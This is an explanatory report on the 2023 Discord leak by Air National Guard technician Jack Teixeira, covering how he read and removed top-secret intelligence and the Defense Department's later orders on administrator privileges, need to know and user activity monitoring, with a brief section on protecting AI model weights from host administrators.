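# Changes to Administrator Privileges in Defense Department Networks after the 2023 Discord Leak

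## What can an administrator see on a classified military network?

In April 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, an airman who maintained computers for an intelligence wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, for posting top-secret intelligence on Discord, an online chat platform. Since then the Defense Department (whose authorized secondary title since 2025 is "Department of War"), the Air Force and Congress have issued new rules for the department's network administrators, also called privileged users. Their accounts can, for example, change how a system works, install software, manage other people's accounts or read any file on a server. A wider programme to rebuild the department's network security, begun before the leak, limits administrators further.

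An administrator can see nearly everything on the machines he controls. On the top-secret network, an administrator could also see a good deal of information unrelated to those machines because he had an account there. A rule that restricts one of these kinds of access may not affect the other.

### The networks and who runs them

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs the department's shared telecommunications backbone. DISA's *Network Services*, a catalogue page from 2012, gives the secrecy level of each of the backbone's three main networks. NIPRNet, the Non-classified Internet Protocol Router Network, carries sensitive but unclassified data. SIPRNet, its counterpart, carries secret data. JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, carries top-secret material and Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), which is intelligence that requires an access approval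 in addition to a clearance. A supply clerk's e-mail would normally travel over NIPRNet, a secret operations order over SIPRNet, and a top-secret report drawn from intercepted communications over JWICS.

Many organizations share responsibility for these networks. In Instruction 8010.01, the Defense Department (2018) made DISA responsible for operating the backbone and for scanning and inspecting SIPRNet and NIPRNet when US Cyber Command directs it to. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) operates, manages and defends JWICS, under agreements with DISA for the parts that use the backbone. Each component (a military department, defense agency, combatant command or other main part of the department) also buys, operates and maintains its own portion of the infrastructure.

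That last provision matters most for administrators. The person who repairs a JWICS terminal at an air base usually works for the base, not the DIA. Teixeira belonged to a support squadron in his own wing, and his supervisors were Guard members. An order from Washington about administrators therefore has to pass through many separate organizations before anyone's account changes.

### Clearance, SCI approval, need to know, account

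People say that somebody "has a clearance" when they mean that he may read secret documents. Several separate decisions hide in that phrase.

According to the *FAQS* page of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), a security clearance is a determination that a person is eligible for access to national security information. DCSA adjudicators make this determination for service members, civilian employees and contractors. The U.S. Army lists three clearance levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and adds that a cleared person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know before seeing classified information. Access to SCI requires a further approval on top of the clearance, and neither decision entitles the holder to any particular document.

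Need to know is the rule that a cleared person may see classified information only if official duties require it. Under Executive Order 12968 (1995), whoever holds the information decides whether the person asking requires it for a lawful government function. This works tolerably well for a paper in a safe, since somebody has to open the safe and can ask why. On a network, a reader can open a file directly, and the holder may never learn of it. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), the service's investigation of the leak, concluded that the older approach "has become insufficient" now that so much classified information is digital. According to the report, a few security standards had already gone further. For top-secret SCI, they also require readers to acquire only what is essential to their assigned duties.

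An account, the last of the four, consists of a name, a means of proving identity and a set of permissions. DISA's *5 Things you should know about the updated DD Form 2875* (2022) describes the form that organizations across the department can use to request access to a system and decide on the request. The account is the only one of the four that the computer itself checks every time. When an airman tries to open a report on foreign troop movements, the server can check whether his account has permission but cannot judge whether he needs the report. The permissions reflect need to know only if someone has set them up to do so.

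### Reading a server and running it

A JWICS server might hold a folder of reports on a foreign army. When an analyst with an ordinary account opens a report in her browser, the server checks that her account belongs to a group with permission to read that folder, then displays the report. She cannot open the neighboring folder, which belongs to another team, or add herself to that team's group.

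The server's administrator installs security patches, replaces failed disks and restores files from backup, and he can do nearly all of this without reading any reports. However, the operating system enforces the permissions on the report folders, and he controls the operating system. He can add his own account to a group that has access, take ownership of the files or copy the whole backup. On many systems he can also switch off the log that would record these actions. Encryption helps if somebody else holds the key, but it helps less on a server that displays the reports to analysts, because the server must decrypt them to do so, and whoever controls it can often read them once they are decrypted.

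An administrator's reach depends on what they run. Rights over one server cover only that server, while rights over the central directory, the system that lists everyone's accounts and groups, extend to every machine that relies on it. Other users have broad rights inside a single application. A database administrator, for example, may be able to read every record in a database without having any rights over the underlying machine. The National Security Agency's *User Pillar*, guidance on managing user accounts, gives system owners and database administrators as examples of privileged users alongside ordinary administrators, and it tells components to look for applications that keep their own lists of accounts. A component that counts only the names in its central directory will miss some of its privileged users.

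### Why maintenance staff often hold both

The Guard wing's computer specialists had JWICS accounts so they could maintain the network. The Air Force Inspector General found that the same access let Teixeira view the intelligence on it.

A technician who repairs a JWICS workstation is surrounded by screens showing top-secret material, so he needs the clearance and the SCI approval even if he does not intend to read any of it. He also needs an account to log in and check that the repair worked. Once logged in, he can read any site on the network that does not restrict its readers, just as other users can. Many organizations give administrators a privileged account for maintenance and an ordinary one for e-mail and browsing. This is sensible for other reasons, but it does not prevent this access, because administrators can open the reports from the ordinary account.

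That leaves the human check, which was weak at Teixeira's wing. Some staff believed that a top-secret clearance with SCI approval, plus access to the system, allowed them to examine anything they could find on JWICS. The investigators rejected this view because computer specialists need access to the system but do not need the intelligence on it. That seems right as a general rule for maintenance, but there will be exceptions, such as when an analyst asks a technician for help with a report that will not load. A workable rule has to allow for these exceptions without giving technicians a standing right to browse.

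A web page that every account holder can open is a separate problem from administrators' privileged rights. Taking away those rights would leave the page open, and restricting the page would not stop an administrator who can rewrite the restriction.

### Least privilege, monitoring and zero trust

Most of the proposed remedies draw on three ideas. The first is least privilege, the rule that each account gets only the access its task requires. Under this rule, an administrator could restart a mail server without being able to open the mailboxes. This is hard to put into practice because many systems combine such powers in a single administrator account.

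User activity monitoring (UAM) is software that records what an identified person does on a computer, in order to detect insider threats. *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM*, from the National Insider Threat Task Force (NITTF), reproduces the government's definition of UAM as the "technical capability to observe and record the actions and activities of an ...". Monitored people can still misbehave, but someone is more likely to notice, provided that the records are reviewed and the monitored person cannot turn the software off.

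Zero trust is a security design that checks each request for access, even one from inside the network. Its principles include least privilege and continuous verification. In one scenario in the NSA guidance, an administrator's account logs in from an unfamiliar device in an unusual place, and the system limits the account to read-only access on critical systems while analysts investigate.

### The rules before April 2023

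Much of what officials ordered after the leak was already formally required. In October 2011, President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, published in the Federal Register as *Structural Reforms To Improve the Security of Classified Networks* (2011). It told the head of every agency that operates or uses classified networks to set up a programme to detect and prevent insider threats. It also created the task force that became the NITTF, to design a government-wide programme that would include "user audits and monitoring". The order applies to all users of classified networks, expressly including contractors and others who operate them, so it covered administrators from the start.

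The NITTF says national minimum standards followed in November 2012. Its *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) lists twenty-six standards in six categories, one of which is monitoring users' activity on networks.

The more technical rule is Directive 504 of the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security standards for government systems that handle classified information or serve military or intelligence functions. These national security systems follow separate rules from ordinary federal systems. Under the 2024 guide's interpretation, the directive requires user activity monitoring on all of them, including every classified system and unclassified systems with information about weapons or military operations. A February 2014 version already defined monitoring. In September 2016, a new version added an annex on privileged users and controls on privileged access, which the NITTF lists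 among the documents it does not release to the public. The government therefore had a written rule specifically about administrators of classified systems more than six years before Teixeira's arrest.

The Defense Department incorporated all this into its own regulations with Directive 5205.16, *The DoD Insider Threat Program* (2014), which it last amended in 2017. The directive required component heads to implement the minimum standards and the department's chief information officer to develop standards for auditing and monitoring. It made the director of the DIA responsible for ensuring that the cybersecurity programme for JWICS gave "effective security against unauthorized disclosure and similar insider threats". Its definition of an insider explicitly includes National Guard personnel and contractors, so it covered a Guard airman with a JWICS account.

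On paper, monitoring of top-secret systems was compulsory well before 2023, so a later document that requires it may add very little. In December 2024 the Defense Department replaced Directive 5205.16 with an instruction of the same number, *The DoD Insider Threat Program* (2024). It requires component heads to ensure that monitoring covers classified systems, including those that contractors run under the national industrial security programme, in accordance with Directive 504. This mostly restates an old duty, though it makes clearer who is responsible for it. The instruction makes a real change to the definition of an insider. The 2014 directive included only people eligible for classified information or for a sensitive position, while the 2024 text includes anyone who has, or once had, authorized access to the department's information, facilities, networks or other resources.

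The executive order and the 2014 directive relied mainly on monitoring people and sharing reports about them. Neither limited what an administrator's account could do. Taking rights away from administrators would therefore be a bigger change than ordering more monitoring.

### Model weights and host administrators

The valuable files on the department's networks now include AI models as well as intelligence reports. The essential part of a model is its weights, the numerical parameters learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model elsewhere.

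The same distinction between analyst and administrator applies to a hosted AI model. Someone who types questions into the model sees only its answers, but its weights are stored as files on the server and must be loaded into memory before it can answer. The person in a position to copy them is the host administrator, a privileged user of the machines that run the model who works for the facility, its contractor or its cloud provider rather than for the model's developer. Reading matters much less here than it did with the reports, because nobody learns much by looking at billions of numbers. A thief needs to take the files away, so rules about who may browse which content offer little protection. Protection must come mostly from limits on privileged rights and on moving data off the machine.

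How much have the measures taken since April 2023 changed what administrators of Defense Department networks can do, beyond repeating what the rules of 2011 to 2021 already required? Where components have made the changes and the changes work, do they also apply to administrators of the machines that host AI models?

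## How did an IT worker come to read and remove top-secret intelligence?

Jack Teixeira found top-secret reports by typing search terms into a workstation at his base. He read them, then copied out passages or printed whole documents and took them home. This went on for more than a year, and people in his unit noticed his interest in intelligence four times. Nothing the government has made public shows that he used administrator privileges to do this.

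Most of the public evidence comes from court filings and the Air Force Inspector General's report. The report is dated August 2023 but became public on 11 December, according to *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks* (Benjamin, 2023).

### The job and the account

Teixeira enlisted in September 2019 and received his top-secret clearance with SCI approval in June 2021. He worked in the 102nd Intelligence Support Squadron, part of the 102nd Intelligence Wing at Otis Air National Guard Base on Cape Cod. The Air Force Inspector General gives his title as Cyber Transport Systems Apprentice, while prosecutors give it as Cyber Defense Operations Journeyman, and neither title indicates what his account could change. *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, has the clearest description of his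 work, which was mainly maintaining and troubleshooting other wing members' classified workstations.

In July 2021 he signed several agreements about his use of those systems. The U.S. Department of Justice attached two of them to its *Government's Supplemental Motion in Support of Pretrial Detention* (2023), filed that April to keep him in custody. In one, he promised not to "access, research, or change any account, file, record, or application" that his job did not require. The other, which applied to every user of the intelligence group's systems, forbade him to install software or to touch system administration resources. It also warned that built-in precautions would provide little security unless each user took personal responsibility.

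Teixeira had agreed in writing not to browse, about seven months before the first searches that investigators found. The rule was clear enough, but it worked only if he chose to follow it.

### From typed summaries to photographs

Officials have given different dates for the start of the leak. The U.S. Attorney's Office puts it in January 2022, and the Air Force Inspector General, citing the FBI, puts the first posts in February 2022. An FBI agent's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Criminal Complaint* (Lueckenhoff, 2023) gives December 2022, but that date comes from a witness who described one Discord server (a group of chat rooms). Teixeira's messages support the earlier dates, since in April 2023 he asked another user to find and delete his posts from February 2022.

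Russia invaded Ukraine that month, and the war became his main subject. An audit found that he had run hundreds of searches, many of them about the war, and opened hundreds of classified reports. Some searches had no plausible connection with any military job. On or around 30 July 2022, he looked up "Ruby Ridge", a deadly 1992 siege in Idaho, and several mass shootings, including the one at Uvalde.

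At first he typed out paragraphs of text and posted them. In December 2022 he told another user that he was "not gonna type out 35 pages" and picked out the important parts instead. He also worried that somebody would see him transcribing. According to Lueckenhoff's witness, he therefore began taking documents home and photographing them, and the photographs appeared on Discord from about January 2023. They gave his readers whole pages with their classification markings. At the plea hearing, a prosecutor said that he had "accessed and printed hundreds of classified documents", Good Morning America reported.

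His lawyers called the audience a small private community. In a second detention motion, filed in May 2023, the U.S. Department of Justice replied that he had posted to several servers, one with at least 150 users, and that some readers had logged on from foreign internet addresses. In March 2023 he announced that he would stop his regular updates but offered to answer private requests from users about their own countries.

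News of the leak broke around 6 April. That day Teixeira searched classified reporting for the word "leak", apparently to see whether investigators had identified him. The next day he told another user to keep quiet and pass the message on. The FBI arrested him at home in North Dighton on 13 April, and agents found a smashed tablet, laptop and game console in a dumpster there.

### The plea, the sentence and the court-martial

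Teixeira pleaded guilty in federal court in March 2024 to six counts of willfully retaining and transmitting national defense information. In the plea agreement, *United States v. Jack Douglas Teixeira* (2024), both sides accepted a prison term of 132 to 200 months. His lawyers asked for 11 years. In November 2024, Judge Indira Talwani sentenced him to 15 years, followed by three years of supervised release.

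The agreement did not bind the military, which brought its own charges. In March 2025, at Hanscom Air Force Base, Teixeira pleaded guilty to obstructing justice. In return, prosecutors dropped a charge of disobeying orders, according to Good Morning America's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira pleads guilty to obstructing justice at court-martial*. The judge gave him a dishonorable discharge and no additional jail time. She refused the prosecution's request for a reprimand and a demotion, the Adirondack Daily Enterprise reported in *Pentagon leaker pleads guilty to obstructing justice* (2025).

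### Four incidents and three memos

In July or August 2022, someone in the unit saw Teixeira viewing intelligence on top-secret websites and told his supervisor, but nobody wrote anything down. By then Teixeira had been posting for about five months.

On 15 September a staff sergeant saw Teixeira reading intelligence again and taking notes. Teixeira put the note in his pocket, and the sergeant asked whether he planned to shred it, according to the unit's memo, which Hauptman (2023) described in *Accused Air National Guard leaker had documented history of mishandling classified info*. According to the Inspector General, the unit directed him to shred the note, but nobody checked what was on it or whether he had destroyed it. Two senior sergeants told him to stop taking notes on classified intelligence. The unit recorded the incident in a memorandum for record, an informal document for its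 files, but nobody reported it to the proper security official.

The third incident was at an intelligence briefing on 25 October. Teixeira asked very specific questions and tried to answer others, using what his leaders suspected was top-secret SCI. When they questioned him, he admitted that the information was classified but said it was also available from open sources, a claim the investigators did not believe. A second memo, dated 27 October, noted that he might be ignoring the order he received in September. His superiors repeated the order and told him to concentrate on his job. They also offered to let him explore training for other career fields, including intelligence, but he declined. They again did not tell the security official about the incident.

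On 30 January 2023 a master sergeant saw Teixeira on a JWICS machine, reading intelligence unrelated to his work. The third memo describes this incident, and Good Morning America dates the memo to 4 February. Prosecutors date the observation itself to February, probably because of the memo's date. This time more senior members of the squadron learned of three of the four incidents, and after some discussion the squadron contacted security officials. But it gave them a "substantially minimized version" of the concerns and none of the memos, so they opened no inquiry.

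He still had access after the unit's partial report. In February, he opened the document at the center of the original criminal complaint, a report on the war that included troop movements. He searched for "leak" on 6 April, more than nine weeks after the fourth incident.

The Inspector General concluded that proper reporting would probably have led security officials to restrict his access and would have shortened the leak by several months. That estimate looks reasonable, because a full report on 15 September could have cut off his access before he posted the first photographs. It would not have prevented the leak, because colleagues can report only what they have noticed, and he had been posting text since at least February.

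### Why nobody stopped him

The Inspector General's primary cause is Teixeira's own deliberate conduct. The other causes explain why he had so much time.

Some people in the unit kept quiet because they feared that security officials might "overreact". Others may have been confused about whom to tell. Defense Department and Air Force rules require people to report possible compromises of sensitive compartmented information to the proper security official, but some instructions on security incidents in general also allow people to report to a supervisor, depending on the classification. Some members of the wing thought that telling a supervisor was enough. But investigators found that three people in Teixeira's supervisory chain understood their duty to report and intentionally failed to do so.

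The Air Force also had a central office, the Counter-Insider Threat Hub, to combine warning signs from computer monitoring, personnel files, law enforcement and commanders. A report from an airman would normally reach it through the wing's information protection office and then the major command. The squadron had held back most of what it knew, so the hub could not make full use of its three memos and witnesses.

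Teixeira's duty status also complicated discipline. Since October 2021 he had been on federal active-duty (Title 10) orders while continuing to work at Otis. His local supervisors had to coordinate any disciplinary action with the 201st Mission Support Squadron in Maryland, which some witnesses said took extra time. According to a declaration attached to the May detention motion, the squadron had administrative control of 4,741 Guard members around the world on 15 May 2023, with a staff of seven: a commander, his special assistant, a program administrator, three first sergeants and a lawyer. The Inspector General thought that supervisors might avoid the process by giving verbal warnings or writing informal memos, which is how Teixeira's supervisors handled him.

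#### Reading intelligence looked normal

The squadron encouraged its IT specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings so they would understand why the classified networks mattered. Investigators called this "know your why" effort improper because it gave technicians more highly classified information than they needed to understand the mission. The briefings also made it harder to challenge a technician for reading intelligence, since a sergeant who saw him reading about Ukraine might have sat beside him at a briefing on Ukraine the day before.

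Teixeira continued to receive mixed messages after the first written warning. In September his superiors ordered him to stop researching anything he had no need to know, but in October he attended an intelligence briefing and asked questions.

The IT worker was able to read top-secret intelligence because his wing routinely treated a JWICS account as permission to read what was on the network. The Inspector General attributed this practice partly to inconsistent guidance on need to know.

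#### The night shift and the printer

Teixeira worked on a three-person night crew. When the wing had no intelligence missions at night, the crew was alone in a facility where the Air Force kept top-secret material in open storage, without locking each item in a safe. Their main tasks were to check that the heating and air conditioning worked and to answer the phones. They sometimes went to other parts of the building for maintenance inspections, so each of them could spend hours unsupervised.

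The unit had no permission controls to monitor print jobs and no rules about printed products. The Inspector General concluded that anyone on the night shift had "ample opportunity" to open JWICS sites and print large quantities without detection. The investigators did not limit this finding to people with special network rights.

Paper was easier to remove than electronic media, which the unit controlled more strictly. The user agreement required staff to check discs and drives in and out of the secure facility through the information assurance office. The public documents do not show how Teixeira carried the paper out, or whether anyone searched people as they left.

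#### Vetting and the unit's culture

The background investigation for his clearance found negative information. Adjudicators weighed it under the federal guidelines, cleared him, and notified the wing of the decision without sharing the details. The Inspector General did not describe the information, but it probably concerned an incident at his high school. In March 2018 the school suspended him after a classmate heard him talk about Molotov cocktails, guns at school and racial threats. The local police then refused him a firearms card. He later wrote to the police that he had discussed the incident with the clearance investigator.

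According to the Inspector General, these findings could have justified enhanced monitoring, and a unit that knew of them might have acted faster on later warning signs. The second claim is uncertain, because Teixeira's supervisors saw him read top-secret intelligence after ordering him to stop and still minimized it. That was much stronger evidence of a security problem than anything he had said at school.

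The Air Force Inspection Agency separately examined the wing's security culture and found that its information security program had lacked meaningful activity before 2023. Leaders had put effort into processing clearances and granting access, but little into checking what people did afterwards. Of the 199 people who took part in the inspectors' feedback sessions, 80% considered security training ineffective and wanted to move it from the crowded annual training day into group discussions. Hindsight may have raised that figure, since the FBI had just arrested a colleague. Participants also said that people left classified terminals unlocked, followed one another through secure doors, went without badges, and trusted coworkers without checking their access or need to know.

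### Did he use administrator rights?

Teixeira could have reached intelligence that his job did not require either by reading what any JWICS account holder could open or by using his technical privileges to get into files that were otherwise closed to him.

The evidence suggests that Jack Teixeira read the intelligence through ordinary user access rather than administrator privileges. Witnesses saw him on intelligence websites, and investigators traced his ability to view the content to his access to JWICS, a top-secret network. He could have done what they describe on the night shift with only a login and a printer.

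The FBI's audit evidence is stronger. It came from another agency, which provides a search system to the whole intelligence community and can record users' searches and the documents they open. A technician who repairs workstations in Massachusetts would not normally have administrator rights over another agency's system. Teixeira probably had only ordinary user access to it, and the system logged his searches under his own identity. In the messages that prosecutors quoted, he boasted about his job in "intel", his weekly use of JWICS and how much he knew, but not about any power over the machines.

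All six counts in the criminal case concern keeping and transmitting information, and none is for a computer crime. The plea agreement increased his sentencing level for abuse of a position of trust, but that fits a trusted reader as well as an administrator. Prosecutors did not mention administrator rights, but they did not need to prove how he had opened each document, so the omission is only weak evidence that he did not use those rights.

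He may well have had administrator rights over his colleagues' machines. The agreement he signed in July 2021 forbade users to install or configure software and hardware, but a technician who followed it strictly could hardly have repaired a workstation. Either other people did the installing and configuring, or he had a further authorization that prosecutors did not attach to their motion. Having administrator rights would not show that he used them to obtain intelligence.

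Several gaps prevent a firm answer:

- **The full report.** The public has only the executive summary. In October 2024 his lawyers obtained permission to file the complete report under seal, as The Boston Globe reported.
- **The first weeks.** The search records begin on 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion, as emptywheel's *Jack Teixeira's February 2022 Logs* points out. Prosecutors date his searches from January. The government has not explained whether the earlier records had expired or never existed.
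- **The wing's own machines.** The FBI described an audit of searches and opened documents. It did not disclose whether anyone had checked the servers and workstations at Otis for misuse of privileged accounts.
- **Restricted sites.** No public document lists the sites that he opened or the groups to which his account belonged. Some pages may have been open to every JWICS user, while others may have relied on permissions that somebody had given him.

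Teixeira could fill some of these gaps. His lawyers said he answered every question in a debriefing of nearly four hours, but the government has not published his answers. On present evidence, he could have carried out the leak as the government describes it by viewing and printing documents as an ordinary user, though he may have used privileged access to get a few of them.

If the wing had taken away every administrator right that Teixeira held at the start of 2022, he would still have had his JWICS account, the search page, the printer and the empty building, and he could have carried on much as he did.

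Controls on printing would have affected the photographs but not the summaries he had posted for most of the previous year. Monitoring could have caught both if someone had compared his searches with his job. The network was already recording his searches, but no public document shows that anyone reviewed the records before the leak became news. The most direct remedy would have been for intelligence sites to deny access to maintenance staff who did not need the content, because he could not have copied or printed pages he could not open.

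Teixeira probably never needed administrator rights. But once the sites block technicians, anyone who holds those rights has an obvious way around the restriction, which is a good reason to limit them.

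## What did the Pentagon and the Air Force order after the leak?

Defense Department leaders signed at least five memoranda about the leak between April and June 2023. Most of their orders concerned people's approvals, paper documents and secure rooms. One memorandum dealt directly with administrators. In it, on 24 April, the department's chief information officer told components to remove privileged accounts from people who no longer needed them. The department has not published how many accounts the components removed. A later plan for one office to oversee monitoring on every network appears to have lapsed.

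### The April memoranda

On 12 April, the day before the FBI arrested Teixeira, the deputy secretary of defense sent out a page of reminders that changed nobody's access. The Defense Department (2023) told its staff that the leaked documents were still classified and that nobody should download them from public websites, speculate about them or discuss them with unauthorized people.

Two days later, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a 45-day review of security policies, led by the under secretary of defense for intelligence and security. Officials also began removing people from distribution lists for classified material. Pentagon spokeswoman Sabrina Singh gave the example of a list of ten people, one of whom had moved to another job in the department but still received the e-mails. Breaking Defense's *After leak, Pentagon purges some users’ access to classified programs* reported that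 officials had already removed some people, but Singh would not say how many. Shorter lists would have withheld little from Teixeira, because he found his reports by searching.

In a memorandum to everyone in the department on 17 April, Austin gave components until 2 May to check their compliance with a list of security standards and report what they found (Defense Department, 2023). Much of the list was familiar, including locked containers, end-of-day checks, approved couriers, annual training and a ban on using WhatsApp or Signal for non-public information. Austin also told anyone who learned of a possible compromise to report it to both the chain of command and the security manager. This was a useful clarification because some members of Teixeira's wing had thought that telling a supervisor was enough.

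Austin asked components to check that they followed existing rules on network access controls, auditing and monitoring, and to apply least privilege to classified data. That wording concerns what people can read, and he did not mention the power to change a system. He also listed measures that officials might take next, including inspecting more people as they enter and leave secure facilities and allowing printing on JWICS only by exception. No public record shows that the printing rule took effect across the department.

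#### The order on privileged accounts

John Sherman, the chief information officer, turned these general instructions into a list of requirements that components had to confirm they met. In a memorandum of 24 April, he gave them until 26 May to use a reporting tool called CyberScope to certify the systems they owned or managed. He planned to keep a "cybersecurity scorecard" of the results, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO issues ‘data call’ to assess compliance with information security protocols*.

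Sherman required system owners to restrict classified data by need to know and not just by clearance, and to limit printing. They also had to remove privileged accounts and access from people who no longer needed them, and reduce the privileges that software runs with. A program that runs with administrator rights can often do whatever an administrator can, so a user who controls the program may be able to use those rights.

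The remaining items on the list dealt with monitoring users. Components had to turn on auditing for every system that handled classified information and put monitoring software on classified workstations and other devices. Nextgov's *DOD components on the clock to certify compliance with classified access rules* (2023) quotes a passage that applies these checks to SIPRNet as well as to top-secret systems. Sherman promised a minimum set of triggers, the patterns of activity that make monitoring software raise an alert. He also told officials to validate monitoring on the top-secret systems that host websites and shared workspaces, the kind of system on which Teixeira read his reports.

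Components reported on JWICS and other systems that carry SCI through the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. So JWICS, the network at the center of the leak, may be missing from Sherman's scorecard.

At a conference in May 2023, Sherman's deputy, David McKeown, called the guidance reminders about "things that people are supposed to be doing in the first place", according to the transcript of Defense One's *Opening Keynote* (2023). He said the department had installed monitoring software on all its classified networks years earlier, and was now checking that it was still there and that its rules could detect excessive downloads or people going where they should not. He called least privilege the key thing, because Teixeira had a proper clearance and a network account but no need to know what he read. McKeown wanted automated checks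 that would stop such a person before he opened a document.

He also admitted that the department was "not really logging everything that we should right now", which casts some doubt on the certifications due about a week later. Each component's information chief vouched for that component's systems, but could have done so in good faith without knowing about gaps at a base far down the chain of command. The Defense Department has published neither the certifications nor the scorecard.

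### What the 45-day review found

The Defense Department never released the review, as Federal News Network reported at the time. Instead, the Defense Department (2023) published a fact sheet of findings and recommendations, and a senior official took questions from reporters anonymously on 5 July.

The reviewers had components assess themselves with a 50-question survey on personnel security, the safeguarding of information, physical security, and training. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon review finds no ‘single point of failure’ in Discord leaks* reports an official's view that several factors contribute to any security incident. The official blamed ambiguous policies for inconsistencies that grew "as you get further and further out into the department", and thought that differences between the rules for secret, top-secret and SCI material should be either meaningful or removed.

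The 45-day review examined the department's policies, while the Air Force and law enforcement were still investigating Teixeira's unit. The review's finding of "no single point of failure" therefore did not clear the unit.

The self-assessment was quick but not very searching. A headquarters can confirm from a questionnaire that it has a need-to-know policy, but it is much less likely to learn that a three-person night crew at one of its bases can print top-secret reports unobserved. *Austin directs DOD components to reinforce classified safeguards following security review* (Clark, 2023), published by the department's news service, reports an official's finding that most cleared personnel comply with the rules. That finding deserves some caution for the same reason, since the wing at Otis might also have given a reassuring answer in 2022.

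The department's past audits and evaluations were better evidence than the survey answers. On 20 July, its inspector general announced a special report on lessons from those published over the previous decade, covering both cyber and physical weaknesses in the protection of classified information (DoD OIG, 2023). The report is classified, so outsiders cannot compare its findings with the survey answers.

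According to Clark, the department also promised to guard against an "overcorrection" that would slow the sharing of intelligence with people who need it. A rule that hides a report from technicians can also hide it from an analyst who needs it, if nobody thought to add that analyst to the access list.

### The memorandum of 30 June 2023

Austin approved the review's initial findings and issued a second round of orders on 30 June.

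The Pentagon first ordered component heads to produce plans to enter all their personnel in the department's security databases and to assign each person to a security management office, which looks after clearance records. Federal News Network gives 31 August 2023 as the deadline for both plans, while Breaking Defense gives 21 August for the databases. Teixeira worked in Massachusetts while a squadron in Maryland had administrative control of him, and a warning can easily fail to reach the right people when someone's record is kept away from where he works. The department has not reported how many people the components found without a security management office.

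The June order required components outside the intelligence community to confirm by 30 September 2023 that each person with SCI access still needed it and had signed a nondisclosure agreement. Austin had already ordered a full review of this kind in April, so the June order mostly set a new date. It may not have applied to an intelligence wing like Teixeira's. Where it did apply, a technician who repairs JWICS workstations would probably have passed, because he needs SCI access to enter the room. The department has not published the number of approvals it withdrew.

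Austin also asked the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency to run a pilot project with the Air Force to make the results of continuous vetting, the automated checks that follow cleared people after their first investigation, more easily available to commanders and supervisors. There are signs that the Defense Department followed through. Its December 2024 insider threat instruction made the agency's director responsible for sharing such information with components and for running a department-wide hotline for reports about insiders. Service members can use the hotline to report concerns to someone other than their own supervisor. Continuous vetting would have helped less with the negative information in Teixeira's file, which came from his original background investigation.

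#### Top Secret Control Officers

The memorandum required components to appoint Top Secret Control Officers and directed the chief information officer and the under secretary for intelligence to issue guidance "immediately". A control officer keeps a register of top-secret documents and records each one's receipt, copying, transfer and destruction.

Officials disagreed about whether this was a new duty. In his April memorandum, Austin wrote that components were already "required to comply with policy requirements to designate" a control officer (TSCO), and he cited part of the department's information security manual. That part contains the sentence "TSCOs are not required" and leaves the appointment to the head of each organization. Austin may have meant only that components should follow whatever the policy was. But if the secretary's staff could misread the manual, the review's complaint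 about ambiguity was fair.

In April 2022, a year before the arrest, the Air Force relaxed its own version by making the register optional and leaving the full annual inventory of top-secret documents to each commander. If a commander appoints a control officer, two cleared people, one of them from outside the officer's chain of command, must physically sight every document once a year or find written proof of what happened to it. An amendment to the manual that the Department of the Air Force (2025) reissued in August 2025 still made control officers optional. Another document may have imposed the June requirement, but no public record shows one.

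The register would have done little to stop Teixeira. It covers paper and physical media such as removable disks, and it excludes SCI, which has separate accounting rules. A report on a JWICS website isn't on paper or a disk until someone prints or copies it, and the control officer then has to rely on that person to mention it.

#### Access to data, rooms and devices

The under secretary and the chief information officer had until 28 August 2023 to put in place a "phased approach" to manage access to classified data and hold people accountable for it. Of the June orders, this one could have come closest to addressing the problem at Otis, where a JWICS account worked in practice as permission to read. The phrase could mean anything from a new permission group on every intelligence website to more reminders. The department has not published the phases, so nobody outside it can tell which of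 these measures its components carried out.

The orders on secure rooms were more concrete. Austin told the under secretary to set up a central system for tracking the department's sensitive compartmented information facilities, where staff handle SCI, and similar facilities for special access programmes, which protect especially sensitive projects. By 30 September 2024, components also had to budget for equipment to detect phones and other electronic devices in these rooms. Such equipment would catch someone who photographs a screen at work, but not someone who carries paper out and photographs it at home, as Teixeira did. The department has not announced that the tracking system is finished or said how many rooms have detectors.

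### What became of the Joint Management Office?

Austin's most ambitious order was for a plan to create a Joint Management Office for Insider Threat and Cyber Capabilities, which would oversee user activity monitoring and improve threat detection on all the department's networks. The plan was due within 90 days, around 28 September 2023.

The senior official who briefed reporters said that insider threat staff use monitoring to look for people who might do harm, while the chief information officer's staff care about who can reach which data. If both groups managed the programme together, the official explained, monitoring decisions would serve both purposes. This makes sense because a record of searches helps little unless someone checks it against what the searcher needs to know.

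The department already had a central body for insider threats. It created the DOD Insider Threat Management and Analysis Center in 2014 after a shooting at the Washington Navy Yard, as ClearanceJobs recalled when Austin announced the new office. Components send the center reports about people whose behavior crosses certain thresholds, and it recommends what to do about them, according to DCSA's *DOD Insider Threat Management and Analysis Center (DITMAC)*. The center's main work begins after a component has noticed someone, whereas the proposed office would have overseen the monitoring used to detect such people. The proposal had a loose precedent in a March 2017 memorandum from the under secretary's office on establishing an "Insider Threat Enterprise Program Management Office".

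No public record shows that the Joint Management Office ever opened, and the later documents point the other way.

On 29 August 2023, a month before the plan was due, the under secretary's office issued a memorandum titled "Stand-down of the Non-Secure Internet Protocol Router User Activity Monitoring Program". The text is not public, but the title indicates that it halted a monitoring programme on NIPRNet, the unclassified network. The office meant to improve monitoring on all networks would therefore have had one fewer programme to oversee when it started.

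In February 2024, Gurpreet Bhatia, the Pentagon's principal director for cybersecurity, told an audience in Virginia that components had monitoring tools and some software for analyzing behavior but still had to integrate the two. He also complained about tips that are received but get no response. Defense One's *The Pentagon may need machines to help stop insider threats* (2024) reports his remarks but does not mention a joint office.

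The strongest evidence is the December 2024 instruction, which assigns responsibilities in the insider threat programme and gives none to the Joint Management Office. The under secretary and the chief information officer must coordinate with each other on monitoring, which keeps the idea of joint oversight but without an office to carry it out. Each component's insider threat programme decides what monitoring software to buy and how to configure and use it, in consultation with the component's own information chief. On unclassified systems, components monitor according to their own priorities and risk assessments.

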